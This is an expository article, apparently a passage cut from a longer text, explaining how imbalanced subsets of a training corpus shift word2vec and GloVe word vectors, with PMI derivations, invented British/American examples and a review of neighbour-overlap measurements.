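# Corpus-composition bias in word embeddings: how imbalanced subsets of training text shift learned word meanings

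## Word embeddings, corpora and the subsets inside them

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, called its vector, so that a computer can compare meanings by arithmetic. A program works out the numbers from a large body of text, the corpus, without anyone having to define the words. The method rests on the distributional hypothesis, which linguists put forward in the 1950s and which holds that words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this with *ongchoi*, a word borrowed from Cantonese. Someone who doesn't know the word but reads about ongchoi with garlic, ongchoi over rice and ongchoi leaves in salty sauces will guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard appear in the same contexts.

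The words that appear near a given word differ from one kind of text to another, however, and most corpora mix several kinds. Corpus-composition bias is the shift in a word's vector toward the meaning it has in the kind of text that supplies most of its occurrences.

### Counting the company a word keeps

The simplest embedding is a table of counts. Choose a window, say four words on either side, and go through the corpus. Each time one word falls inside another's window, add one to the cell for that pair. The total is the pair's co-occurrence count, and the row of cells belonging to a word already serves as a vector for it. Jurafsky and Martin print some counts from Wikipedia:

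| | near *pie* | near *data* | near *computer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cherry* | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| *digital* | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| *information* | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

*Digital* and *information* are clearly similar, even though the counts for *information* are about twice as large. Cosine similarity measures this as the cosine of the angle between the two words' vectors. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths.

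$$\cos(v,w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Dividing by the vectors' lengths keeps frequent words, which have large counts everywhere, from looking similar to everything. The similarity is 0.996 between *digital* and *information* but only 0.018 between *cherry* and *information*.

A word's nearest neighbours are the words whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity with its own. In vectors from the Stanford NLP Group, the neighbours of *frog* begin with *frogs*, *toad*, *litoria* and *leptodactylidae* (the last two are a genus and a family of frogs). Neighbour lists are the most readable part of an embedding, but they depend on the size of the context window used in training. Jurafsky and Martin cite an experiment on *Hogwarts*, the school in the Harry Potter books. With a window of two words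 on each side, its neighbours were other fictional schools, such as *Sunnydale*, while with five words on each side they were *Dumbledore* and *Malfoy*.

Raw counts have a defect, which is that *the* occurs near nearly every word and so tells us little about any of them. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by asking how much more often two words co-occur than they would by chance:

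$$\text{PMI}(i,j) = \log \frac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}$$

Here $p(i,j)$ is the share of all co-occurrences that pair word $i$ with word $j$, while $p(i)$ and $p(j)$ are the shares that involve each word. If each word has a share of one in a thousand, chance alone would pair them in one co-occurrence out of a million. If they are actually paired in eight out of a million, their PMI is the natural logarithm of 8, about 2.1. A pair that never co-occurs would have a PMI of minus infinity, so researchers usually set that cell to zero.

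### What word2vec and GloVe optimise

A count vector has as many entries as the vocabulary has words, and most of them are zero. The two best-known embedding methods, word2vec and GloVe, produce much shorter vectors. The most common length is perhaps 300 numbers, and Yin and Shen (2018), in *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding*, suspect that this is mostly because an influential early paper happened to use it. Both methods output a static word embedding, which is a table with one fixed vector per word, regardless of the sentence the word appears in. The individual numbers have no meaning of their own, because rotating the whole table changes them but leaves every cosine the same. Any comparison of meanings must therefore use the relations between words.

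*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes a version of word2vec's skip-gram method, which learns by prediction. Every word starts with a random vector. The program takes a word and a real neighbour from the text, such as *apricot* and *jam*, and draws a few random words from the vocabulary, such as *Tolstoy* and *matrix*. It then adjusts the vectors so that a simple classifier can tell the real neighbour from the random words. The classifier uses the dot product (the sum of products in the cosine formula, without the division), so each step moves *apricot* toward *jam* and away from *Tolstoy* and *matrix*. The classifier serves only to train the vectors, which are the embedding.

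GloVe starts from the finished table of counts. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, look for vectors whose dot products, plus a constant for each word, come as close as possible to the logarithms of the co-occurrence counts:

$$w_i \cdot \tilde{w}_j + b_i + \tilde{b}_j \approx \log X_{ij}$$

$X_{ij}$ is the count for words $i$ and $j$. The method minimises the squared error, giving each pair a weight that rises with its count until the count reaches 100, then stays constant. This limits the influence of rare pairs, which are mostly noise, and keeps very common pairs from dominating.

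Pennington and colleagues used the logarithm so that ratios of probabilities would become differences between vectors. In their example, from a corpus of six billion words, *solid* is 8.9 times as probable near *ice* as near *steam*, and *gas* is about a twelfth as probable. For *water*, which goes with both, and *fashion*, which goes with neither, the ratio is close to one. The ratios show which words distinguish *ice* from *steam* much more clearly than the raw probabilities do.

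The two methods look quite different and turn out to be close relatives. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that skip-gram with random negative examples is implicitly factorising the table of PMI values, shifted by a constant. To factorise here means to find short vectors whose dot products reproduce the entries of the table as well as they can. GloVe comes to nearly the same thing with a different constant, according to earlier work that Qi, Bagheri and colleagues (2024), in *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings*, bring together. (A third common method, fastText, is skip-gram with vectors for fragments of a word's spelling, which helps with rare and unknown words.)

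This relationship matters for corpus composition because, apart from some randomness in training, a corpus affects the vectors only through how often its words occur near one another. Changing the mix of texts changes these counts, and therefore the vectors.

### The analogy test

Researchers often evaluate word embeddings with analogies such as *Paris* is to *France* as *Madrid* is to *Spain*. To fill in *Paris*, they subtract the vector for *Spain* from the vector for *Madrid*, add the vector for *France*, and find the nearest word by cosine similarity. The answer counts as correct only if that word is exactly *Paris*. The standard set contains 19,544 questions, some about meaning and some about grammar (*dance* is to *dancing* as *fly* is to *flying*), and the best GloVe vectors of 2014 scored 75%.

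That score slightly overstates how well the vectors perform. The search must exclude the three input words, because otherwise the nearest word is usually one of them or a variant. For example, an unrestricted search completes "*cherry* is to *red* as *potato* is to" with *potato*. Jurafsky and Martin add that the method works well for frequent words and certain relations, such as capitals and inflections, but less well elsewhere.

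Scores on the test also depend on the kind of text in the corpus. Pennington and colleagues trained vectors on 1.6 billion tokens (running words) of Wikipedia and on 4.3 billion tokens of newswire. The Wikipedia vectors scored higher on the questions about meaning, despite the smaller corpus. Pennington and colleagues attribute this largely to the many questions about cities and countries, which Wikipedia covers thoroughly. A high score therefore partly reflects how well the corpus matches the test's topics, so a lower score for a rebalanced embedding may not mean that it has lost quality.

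### How corpora come to be lopsided

A subset is a group of texts in a corpus that share some property, such as the region they come from, their authors' gender, their period or their topic. Subsets are rarely equal in size because people build corpora from the text they can get.

The best-known GloVe vectors of 2014 were trained on Wikipedia and Gigaword, a newswire archive, with news making up about 73% of the tokens. Ten years later, Wikipedia had roughly doubled in size. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) retrained the vectors in *A New Pair of GloVes* and included two copies of Gigaword to offset that growth. This kept news at about 74% of the tokens, whereas a single copy would have reduced it to about 57%. The choice of proportion affects the word meanings the vectors learn. Because Gigaword's articles date from 1994 to 2010, about three-quarters of the training text for vectors released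 in 2025 is news from 2010 or earlier.

Carlson and colleagues also trained a second, larger set on parts of Dolma, a public collection of text for training language models:

| Part of Dolma | Portion used | Tokens (billions) | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 5% | 87.2 | 40% |
| Reddit | 100% | 68.9 | 32% |
| C4 (web pages) | 40% | 60 | 27% |
| Project Gutenberg (books) | 100% | 2.3 | 1% |

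All of Dolma's Gutenberg books went in, and books still make up one percent. They would need about thirty copies to match Reddit.

Standard training does not distinguish between the subsets of a corpus. For the Dolma vectors, Carlson and colleagues counted co-occurrences in each part separately and then merged the tables. The merged table has one number per word pair, so it no longer shows how often two words occurred together on Reddit and how often in books. Skip-gram never has this information, because each training example consists of a word and its neighbour, with no label for the source of the sentence. Brandl, Lassner and Alber (2020), in *Balancing the composition of word embeddings across heterogenous data sets*, describe the usual result as an incidental merging, in which the subsets are combined in proportions that nobody chose.

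### Two things called bias

Writers on embeddings use *bias* in two senses. A word's vector can be biased toward the way one subset of the corpus uses the word, or the vectors can encode a stereotype about a social group, such as an association between men and science. Correcting one kind of bias does not necessarily correct the other.

Brandl and colleagues give a clear example of the first. They took 12,236 Wikipedia articles on the arts, where *shooting* mostly refers to photographs and films, and 24,473 on politics, where it mostly refers to guns. They trained one embedding on both sets together and one on each set alone, then compared the 100 nearest neighbours of *shooting* in each. The joint list shared 51 neighbours with the politics list and 23 with the arts list. Brandl and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger number of politics articles. That is probably right, but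 settling it would require counting how often *shooting* occurs in each set. The only fault in the joint vector is that it represents the film sense of the word poorly, and no social group is involved.

For the second sense, the famous case is one that Jurafsky and Martin cite from a 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues. In word2vec vectors trained on news text, the occupation closest to *computer programmer* minus *man* plus *woman* was *homemaker*. The example is a bit weaker than it looks. If the search barred its input words, as analogy searches ordinarily do, then *computer programmer* could not have come back as the answer however even-handed the vectors were. Firmer evidence comes from Caliskan and colleagues, who in 2017 used plain cosines in GloVe vectors. African-American names such as *Leroy* and *Shaniqua* lay closer to unpleasant words, and European-American names such as *Brad*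 and *Courtney* closer to pleasant ones, in line with the associations that psychologists had measured in people. (Their scoring method is WEAT, the Word Embedding Association Test.)

A stereotype of this kind does not require an imbalance between subsets. Suppose someone shuffles the sentences of a corpus and splits them into two parts. Apart from chance differences, both parts use every word in the same way, so vectors trained on both parts together cannot favour one part's usage over the other's. The vectors for the names are still close to those for unpleasant words. The same is true if one part is ten times the size of the other.

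The two can coincide. If one subset carries a stereotype that the others lack and also supplies most of the relevant words, an embedding that leans toward that subset also picks up the stereotype. Whether this happens has to be checked for each corpus.

### Where static embeddings survive

Most current language technology uses contextual models, which compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word. BERT, a model from 2018, is the usual point of comparison, and large language models are also contextual. *Shooting* gets one vector in a sentence about a suspect and another in a sentence about a camera crew, so the two uses no longer have to share a single vector. But the model still has fewer examples of the rarer use to learn from.

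Static embeddings are still used, and Carlson and colleagues name three cases: languages and settings with little data, systems that have to run on little compute, and research that needs an interpretable model. *Leveraging sentiment analysis of food delivery services reviews using deep learning* (2025), for instance, describes word2vec as an input for a routine task, sorting customer reviews. Newer models are not necessarily better for questions about single words. Qi and colleagues found that refined count-based methods did about as well as BERT at matching human judgements of word similarity.

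The choice of text still affects the results. The 2014 GloVe vectors have no entry for *covid*. Carlson and colleagues tested old and new vectors on picking out the names of people, places and organisations in 2023 news articles from outside the United States. With vectors of 50 numbers, the update raised the score from 82.1 to 84.6 out of 100. With 300 numbers, it raised the score only from 84.5 to 84.9, while the Dolma vectors reached 86.2. Dolma's web pages and Reddit threads may explain its higher score, but that corpus is also about eighteen times larger, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of content from that of size.

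Social scientists also still use static embeddings, treating the vectors as a record of attitudes in a body of text. Often they want to study the subsets themselves. *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* (2024) notes that static embeddings are easy to train separately for different languages, periods and demographic groups. Researchers who do this have to consider corpus composition in a way that an engineer might not. *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text* (2024) used word2vec vectors from two sources. Google Books supplied about 850 billion tokens. The Corpus of Historical American English has only about 410 million, but it keeps fiction and non-fiction equally balanced throughout. If vectors from Google Books change between two decades, people's attitudes may have changed, or the mix of books may have. A corpus with a constant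 mix of genres makes the second explanation much less likely, but using it means giving up nearly all of the data.

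## How text from several subsets is merged into one word vector

A word's vector reflects a subset more strongly when the subset makes up more of the corpus and when the word occurs more often within it. The word's frequency can easily outweigh the subset's size, so the same corpus can produce a vector closer to American usage for one word and closer to British usage for another.

### Each word has its own mix

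The first step in merging subsets is to add their co-occurrence tables. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) treat the co-occurrence table of a corpus as the sum of its documents' tables, so removing a document means subtracting its table. The same holds for subsets, since a subset is a group of documents. GloVe counts distant neighbours for less (two words *d* places apart add 1/*d* to their count), but these fractions add up in the same way.

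To illustrate the addition with invented numbers, suppose a corpus has 90 million tokens of American English and 10 million of British English. *Pants*, which means trousers in America and underpants in Britain, occurs 100 times per million tokens in both. *Queue* occurs 10 times per million in the American text, mostly in passages about computers, and 360 times per million in the British text, mostly in passages about people standing in line.

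| | American occurrences | British occurrences | American share | British share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *pants* | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| *queue* | 900 | 3,600 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The corpus is 90% American, and yet four out of five occurrences of *queue* are British. The smaller subset dominates that word. In general, if subset $k$ makes up a fraction $s_k$ of the corpus and word $w$ has frequency $r_k(w)$ in it, the subset's share of the word is

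$$a_k(w) = \frac{s_k\, r_k(w)}{\sum_j s_j\, r_j(w)}$$

With a 9:1 corpus, a word has to be nine times as frequent in the British text for the two subsets to contribute equally. In the Wikipedia example, which has twice as many politics articles as arts articles, *shooting* would have to be twice as frequent in the arts articles, assuming articles of similar length.

### What happens to PMI

Write $P_k(c|w)$ for the fraction of word $w$'s neighbours in subset $k$ that are the word $c$. Because the counts add up, the same fraction in the whole corpus is a weighted average:

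$$P(c|w) = \sum_k a_k(w)\, P_k(c|w)$$

(Strictly, the weights are shares of the word's co-occurrences. These nearly equal its shares of occurrences, since almost every occurrence has a full window of neighbours.) PMI compares this fraction with how common $c$ is overall, so the joint PMI is

$$\text{PMI}(w,c) = \log \frac{\sum_k a_k(w)\, P_k(c|w)}{P(c)}$$

The weights in the numerator are specific to $w$, while $P(c)$ depends on how common $c$ is in each subset and on how large the subsets are. How much a small subset loses therefore depends on both $w$ and $c$. The results in the rest of this subsection are derived from the formula, and the figures for particular words are invented.

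Suppose that *underwear* is equally common in both varieties but occurs near *pants* only in the British text, where the pair is 50 times as frequent as expected by chance. In the British text alone, the pair's PMI is log 50, or 3.9. In the joint corpus, only a tenth of the occurrences of *pants* are British, so the pair is just 5 times as frequent as expected by chance, and its PMI is 1.6. For a context word of this kind, PMI falls by $\log(1/a_B)$, where $a_B$ is the British share of the occurrences of *pants*, so the fall here is 2.3. For a context word that occurs near *pants* only in the American text, PMI falls by $\log(1/0.9)$, or about 0.1.

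Now suppose that *knickers* occurs only in the British text. Nine-tenths of the occurrences of *pants* are in text where *knickers* never appears, so the share of *pants* occurrences with *knickers* nearby is a tenth of what it is in the British text alone. But *knickers* is also a tenth as common in the whole corpus as in the British text, so the share expected by chance falls by the same factor. The PMI of *pants* and *knickers* is therefore the same as in the British text alone.

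The two effects cancel because the British share of *pants* equals the British share of the corpus, $s_B$. In general, a word's PMI with a British-only word changes by $\log(a_B/s_B)$, where $a_B$ is the British share of the first word's occurrences. For *queue*, the change is log 8, so its PMI with *knickers* is 2.1 higher in the joint corpus than in the British text.

Merging thus preserves a small subset's associations involving its distinctive words but weakens those involving words that all the subsets share. This loss should be smaller for two regional varieties with many local words than for two groups of authors who use the same words to write about different things.

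The gain for *queue* has a side effect. Merging also pulls the distinctive words of a small subset toward one another, whatever they mean. Two unrelated words that occur only in British text, such as *gazump* (to outbid someone for a house after the seller has accepted their offer) and *crumpet*, co-occur there no more than chance predicts, so their PMI within that text is zero. In the joint corpus their PMI is log 10, or 2.3, only because both are confined to the same tenth of the text. For two unrelated American-only words, the equivalent figure is 0.1.

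This may help explain a finding that Brandl and colleagues left unexplained. Many neighbours in their joint embeddings were not neighbours in either subset embedding. Some of these could be words that share an origin rather than a meaning, although chance differences between training runs would also produce new neighbours.

### How skip-gram and GloVe pass it on

Levy and Goldberg derived skip-gram's link to PMI by collecting everything that the training objective contains about a single pair of words. Let $x$ be the dot product of the two vectors, $X_{wc}$ the pair's count, $X_w$ and $X_c$ the totals for each word, $N$ the total for the corpus and $n$ the number of random words drawn for every real neighbour. With $\sigma$ as the function that turns a dot product into a probability, training tries to maximise

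$$X_{wc} \log \sigma(x) + n \frac{X_w X_c}{N} \log \sigma(-x)$$

The left-hand term rewards a large dot product for each real example of the pair. The right-hand term rewards a small one for each time the pair comes up at random. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise:

$$x = \log \frac{X_{wc}\, N}{X_w X_c} - \log n = \text{PMI}(w,c) - \log n$$

*When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) restates this in terms of training examples. If a pair is $R$ times as frequent as chance, then a fraction $R/(R+n)$ of its training examples are real, and the classifier should learn that fraction. With five random words per neighbour, 91% of the examples of *pants* with *underwear* are real in the British text alone. In the joint corpus, half are real, and the best dot product falls from 2.3 to zero, as if the words had no particular connection. Levy and Goldberg also tested a sparse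 table that subtracts $\log n$ and replaces every negative value with zero. For the joint corpus, that table's entry for *pants* and *underwear* would also be zero, the same as for a pair that never occurs.

In practice, word2vec raises each word's frequency to the power 3/4 before drawing its random words (*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, 2026), so rare words come up more often than they would if drawn in proportion to their frequency. The cancellation for *knickers* is therefore slightly inexact. Making the word ten times rarer lowers its chance level by a factor of only 5.6, so its association with *pants* weakens by about 0.6, apart from a constant that is the same for all pairs.

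The formula also assumes that the vectors are long enough for every dot product to take its best value. Levy and Goldberg measured how far skip-gram vectors fell short of the best possible objective on English Wikipedia. With five random words per neighbour, the shortfall was 39% for vectors of 100 numbers, 36% for 500 and 7% for 1,000. At the usual lengths, then, the vectors only approximate the PMI table, but the approximation is still useful. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) cites work in which directly factorising a table close to PMI gave vectors similar in structure and quality to word2vec's.

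GloVe seems at first to escape the problem. Written out in full, the error it minimises is

$$J = \sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij}) \left( w_i \cdot \tilde{w}_j + b_i + \tilde{b}_j - \log X_{ij} \right)^2$$

where $f$ is the weight of each pair and the $b$ terms are the words' constants. The American text never puts *underwear* near *pants*, so it adds nothing to that count, and $\log X_{ij}$ is the same in the joint corpus as in the British text. GloVe also skips pairs with a count of zero, so it does not treat their absence from American text as evidence against the association.

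But the constants change. Qi and colleagues cite two earlier papers showing that each word's constant closely follows the logarithm of its total count. *Pants* occurs ten times as often in the joint corpus as in the British part, so its constant rises by about 2.3, and its dot product with *underwear* must fall by the same amount to keep the sum unchanged. The constant for *underwear* also rises, but by the same amount as for every context word that is equally common in both varieties. GloVe therefore applies the same penalty as skip-gram, but through its constants.

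### Averaging whole vectors

PMI deals with one pair of words at a time. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, have a result about entire vectors. Their subject was ambiguous words like *tie*, which can be a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. Imagine that someone went through the corpus, labelled every occurrence of a word with its sense, and trained a separate vector for each sense while holding the other words' vectors fixed. If the word has two senses, with $f_1$ and $f_2$ occurrences, its ordinary vector is approximately

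$$v_w \approx \frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\, v_{s_1} + \frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\, v_{s_2}$$

and the approximation improves as the corpus grows.

The proof relies on a simplified model of how text is generated. Each window of text has a topic vector drawn at random from a normal distribution. Given the topic, the words in the window are drawn independently, and a word's probability grows exponentially with the dot product of its vector and the topic vector. Arora and colleagues also assume that the sum that normalizes these probabilities depends almost entirely on the length of the topic vector.

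Under this model, a word's vector can be computed by averaging the vectors of all the words that occur around it, then applying a linear transformation that is the same for every word. The average over all of the word's windows equals the weighted average of the averages for each sense, where each weight is the share of windows in which the word has that sense. Linear transformations preserve weighted averages, so the theorem follows.

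The model assumes that words are drawn independently from a topic, which is not how people write, so it needs checking against real vectors. Arora and colleagues computed the average context of each word in Wikipedia, giving less weight to frequent context words. They fitted the transformation on two-thirds of the vocabulary and used it to predict the GloVe vectors of the rest. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors was between 0.94 and 0.96, compared with about 0.58 without the transformation.

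They tested the theorem itself with pseudowords. They picked random pairs of unrelated words and replaced both words in each pair with a single made-up word throughout the corpus. The vectors of the two original words then serve as known sense vectors, and their weighted average is the predicted vector for the made-up word.

| Pairs replaced | Cosine between GloVe vector and prediction | Relative error |
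|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| 30,000 | 0.77 | 0.51 |

The error is the squared length of the difference divided by the squared length of the prediction. In these runs, the vectors of all other words stayed fixed. When Arora and colleagues instead trained word2vec from scratch and rotated and stretched the new vectors to match the original ones, they got cosines between 0.86 and 0.92.

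These are good scores in a space of 300 dimensions, where unrelated vectors are usually close to perpendicular. They are weaker evidence for the exact weights, because word frequencies vary enormously. A random pair will often contain a common word and a rare one, and the predicted vector is then almost the same as the common word's own vector.

Naturally ambiguous words also provide some evidence. *You Shall Know the Most Frequent Sense by the Company it Keeps* (Hauer, Luan and Kondrak, 2018) assumed that a word's vector is closest to its most frequent sense and used this to guess that sense. The method found the right sense for 48.8% of a sample of ambiguous nouns, against 26.0% for random guessing. This supports the assumption only loosely, because the method also used two other clues, and because the vectors came from film and television subtitles while the correct answers came from a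 different collection of texts, where the most frequent sense may differ.

### From senses to subsets

The proof does not require the labels to be senses, so it would also hold if they marked whether each occurrence of *pants* came from American or British text. The joint vector of *pants* should then be roughly 0.9 times an American vector plus 0.1 times a British one, and for *queue* the weights should be 0.2 and 0.8. This extension is also a derivation, and Arora and colleagues did not study subsets.

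It works best when *pants* is one of few words that the subsets use differently. The theorem holds the other words' vectors fixed, and Arora and colleagues note that pseudowords must be few enough that they don't usually appear near one another. Texts from different centuries, or on unrelated topics, may not meet that condition. Suppose *pants* often occurs near *braces*, a word for trouser straps in Britain and for a dental device in America. The joint vector of *braces* is already a mixture with a large American part. The British occurrences of *pants* are then averaged over context vectors that do not represent British usage, so the result is no longer a mixture of the two vectors that separate training would have produced.

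The drop from 0.91 to 0.77 roughly indicates the damage. Real corpora should mostly do better than 0.77, because the run with 30,000 pairs replaced about 90% of the vocabulary and joined unrelated words, whereas two subsets usually agree at least partly on most words. The pseudoword test doesn't show how much better they would do.

Even for a single word, the averaging theorem and the PMI formula also give different estimates of how much of a minority usage survives. In a modified version of the earlier example, *underwear* occurs near *pants* at the chance level in American text (a PMI of 0) and 50 times as often as chance in British text (a PMI of 3.9). If dot products reproduce PMI, averaging the vectors also averages the PMI values, which gives 0.1 × 3.9, or about 0.4. The actual joint PMI is log(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50), or about 1.8.

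The gap always goes in this direction for context words that are equally common in both subsets, because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Simple averaging therefore understates how much of a rare but strong association remains after merging. The two calculations nearly coincide when the subsets differ only slightly. When the subsets differ greatly, a few hundred numbers per word cannot match every PMI value, and the errors of around 0.3 in the pseudoword test are too large to rule out either calculation. The weighted average is a better guide to which way a vector leans than to how far.

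### A moderate majority looks like a large one

Suppose that averaging does hold, and that a word's uses in two subsets are so different that their vectors are perpendicular. Give both vectors length 1 and mix them 2:1. The mixture has length $\sqrt{2^2+1^2} = \sqrt{5}$, so its cosine is $2/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.89, with the larger part and $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45, with the smaller one. Other proportions work the same way:

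| Mix | Cosine with larger part | Cosine with smaller part |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2:1 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 4:1 (*queue*) | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 9:1 (*pants*) | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At 9:1 the joint vector is practically the American one. Perpendicular uses are an extreme case, however. If the two vectors have a cosine of 0.5, a 2:1 mixture has a cosine of 0.94 with the majority use and 0.76 with the minority use, which is much better represented than in the perpendicular case.

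Lists of nearest neighbours exaggerate the lean towards the larger part further, because they depend only on rank. In the perpendicular 2:1 case, a word that has a cosine of 0.7 with the smaller part and 0 with the larger has a cosine of 0.31 with the mixture. Every word that has a cosine above 0.35 with the larger part and 0 with the smaller ranks ahead of it. A list of the top ten neighbours could easily omit a use that accounts for a third of the target word's occurrences. This also affects neighbour overlap, which compares embeddings through such lists.

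### Thresholds and weights

Small subsets face obstacles unrelated to averaging, starting with the vocabulary cutoff. Embedding programs usually leave out words that occur fewer than a minimum number of times in the whole corpus, so a word used mainly in a small subset may get no vector. Brandl and colleagues required 250 occurrences for their Wikipedia articles and 40 for a smaller set of *New York Times* texts. Pennington and colleagues kept only the 400,000 most frequent words, which has much the same effect.

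In the invented corpus, a minimum count of 250 would remove any British-only word that occurs fewer than 25 times per million British tokens, whereas an American-only word would need only 2.8 occurrences per million American tokens to be kept. A word below the minimum has no vector and is also removed as a context for other words. Distinctive local words are most at risk. The PMI derivation showed that a small subset would otherwise keep these contexts at full strength.

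A larger corpus does not always have a more lenient frequency cutoff. Qi and colleagues trained on a 2024 copy of Wikipedia with 16 billion words but, because of limited computing power, kept only words that occurred at least 10,000 times. This left 15,135 of more than ten million distinct words.

The weight in GloVe's loss comes next. For a pair with count $x$, it is

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} (x/x_{\max})^{0.75} & \text{if } x < x_{\max} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

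with $x_{\max}$ at 100. Pennington and colleagues chose the exponent because it worked modestly better than 1. A pair with a count of 10 gets a weight of 0.18, and one with a count of 90 gets 0.92. Suppose that *pants* has some context word that is specific to its British use and another that is specific to its American use, equally frequent within their own varieties. In a 9:1 corpus their counts might be 10 and 90. An error of a given size on the American pair then costs five times as much, so GloVe fits that pair more closely.

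The low weight sensibly limits the effect of noise, since a count of 10 could easily have been 7 or 13 in another sample of the same kind of text. Repeating the smaller subset's text (upsampling) would raise the count and therefore the weight, but would not make the count more reliable.

Skip-gram also weights frequent pairs more heavily, but without the ceiling at 100. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* gives the exact weight of a pair, which is proportional to its number of training examples, real and random together.

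One feature of word2vec looks as if it might help, since Mikolov and colleagues introduced it to counter the imbalance between rare and frequent words. Before training, the program discards each occurrence of a word with probability

$$1 - \sqrt{t/f(w)}$$

where $f(w)$ here is the word's frequency in the corpus and $t$ is typically one in 100,000. *Pants*, at 100 occurrences per million, would lose about 68% of them. But the program discards American and British occurrences at the same rate, so the shares stay at 0.9 and 0.1. The procedure evens out differences between words and leaves the differences between subsets alone.

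The number of dimensions also affects which patterns a word vector captures. Yin and Shen treat an embedding as a compressed version of a table of signal plus noise. Vectors with few dimensions keep only the strongest patterns in the table. Adding dimensions recovers weaker patterns but also takes in more noise, which distorts the weak patterns most. A usage confined to a tenth of the corpus will often be one of these weak patterns, although this is an inference from their analysis and they did not test it on subsets.

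More text would remove some of these disadvantages. If the invented corpus were a hundred times larger, with the same proportions, the count for the British pair would rise from 10 to about 1,000, giving it full weight in GloVe. A minimum of 250 occurrences would exclude hardly any British word of interest, but 90% of the uses of *pants* would still be American.

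## Measuring how far a word vector leans toward one subset

By the arithmetic of merging, a word's joint vector should lean toward whichever subset supplies most of the word's occurrences. Measuring how strongly this happens in a real corpus requires comparing the joint embedding with embeddings of the separate subsets. Brandl and colleagues compare lists of nearest neighbours rather than subtracting vectors, because each training run gives the embedding a random rotation, which changes the vectors but not their neighbours.

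### Neighbour overlap and the influence gap

Take a word, list its $n$ nearest neighbours in the joint embedding and in a subset embedding, count the words that appear on both lists, and divide by $n$:

$$J_n(w) = \frac{|N_n^{\text{joint}}(w) \cap N_n^{\text{subset}}(w)|}{n}$$

Brandl and colleagues average this neighbour overlap over every word in the vocabulary and then over lists of 5, 10, 25 and 50 neighbours. The influence gap is the joint embedding's overlap with the smaller subset's embedding minus its overlap with the larger subset's, so a negative gap means the joint embedding leans toward the larger subset.

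The experiments used 50-dimensional GloVe vectors trained on two corpora. One contains headlines and opening passages from the *New York Times*, split by date, and the other contains Wikipedia articles on arts and politics.

| | *New York Times* | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller subset | 1990–1999, 33,383 articles | Arts, 12,236 articles |
| Larger subset | 2000–2016, 62,058 articles | Politics, 24,473 articles |
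| Overlap between the two subset embeddings | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Overlap of joint with smaller | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Overlap of joint with larger | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Influence gap | −0.21 | −0.27 |

(The gaps differ from the differences between the printed overlaps by 0.01, presumably through rounding.)

In both corpora, the larger subset has about twice as many articles as the smaller one, and the joint embedding shares about twice as many neighbours with the larger subset's embedding as with the smaller's. An embedding trained only on the 2000–2016 articles already shares 15% of its neighbours with the 1990s embedding. Adding all 33,383 articles from the 1990s raises that figure only to 20%.

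*Shooting* has 23 neighbours out of 100 from the arts list and 51 from the politics list, a gap of −0.28. This is almost exactly the average for the whole Wikipedia vocabulary, though the comparison is rough because the average uses shorter lists. Few words can have meanings as different as a film shoot and a gun attack, so it is odd that *shooting* leans no more than the average word. Something besides meaning may be contributing to the average.

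The other example is *war*. Its nearest neighbours begin with *vietnam*, *persian*, *gulf* and *era* in the 1990s articles, and with *ii*, *iraq*, *vietnam* and *fight* in the later ones. The joint list begins with the same four words as the later list, in the order *iraq*, *ii*, *vietnam*, *fight*, followed by *persian*. With lists of five, the joint embedding has an overlap of 0.4 with the 1990s and 0.8 with the later period, so it leans clearly toward the later period. With lists of ten, both overlaps are 0.4 and the gap is zero, because the 1990s list gains two matches, *gulf* and, from its lower half, *ii*, while the later list gains none. Averaging over several list lengths makes the gap less dependent on $n$, but the gap for any single word still means little.

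The average over words is also flawed because it counts rare words as much as common ones. The cutoff of 40 occurrences applied to the *New York Times* corpus as a whole, so a word that just passed it might occur only two or three times in the 1990s articles. Its vector in the 1990s embedding would be little more than its random starting value, and the overlap with any other embedding would be close to zero. Such words widen the gap for reasons unrelated to their meaning. Brandl and colleagues don't break down the results by word frequency, which would show how much these words affect the gap.

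### Two runs on the same text

Chance affects common words as well. Training is partly random, so embeddings trained on the same text differ from one run to the next, and this difference is called retraining noise. Word2vec and GloVe both start from random vectors. Word2vec's result also depends on which words it draws at random and on the order in which it reads the documents.

Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, trained word2vec three times on the same arts articles from the *New York Times*. Only *metropolitan* and *national* were among the ten nearest neighbours of *international* in all three runs. One list included *folk* and *philadelphia*, another *chicago* and *whitney*, and a third *jazz* and *glimmerglass*. On average, two lists shared four of their ten words, an overlap of 0.4, even though the training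 text was identical.

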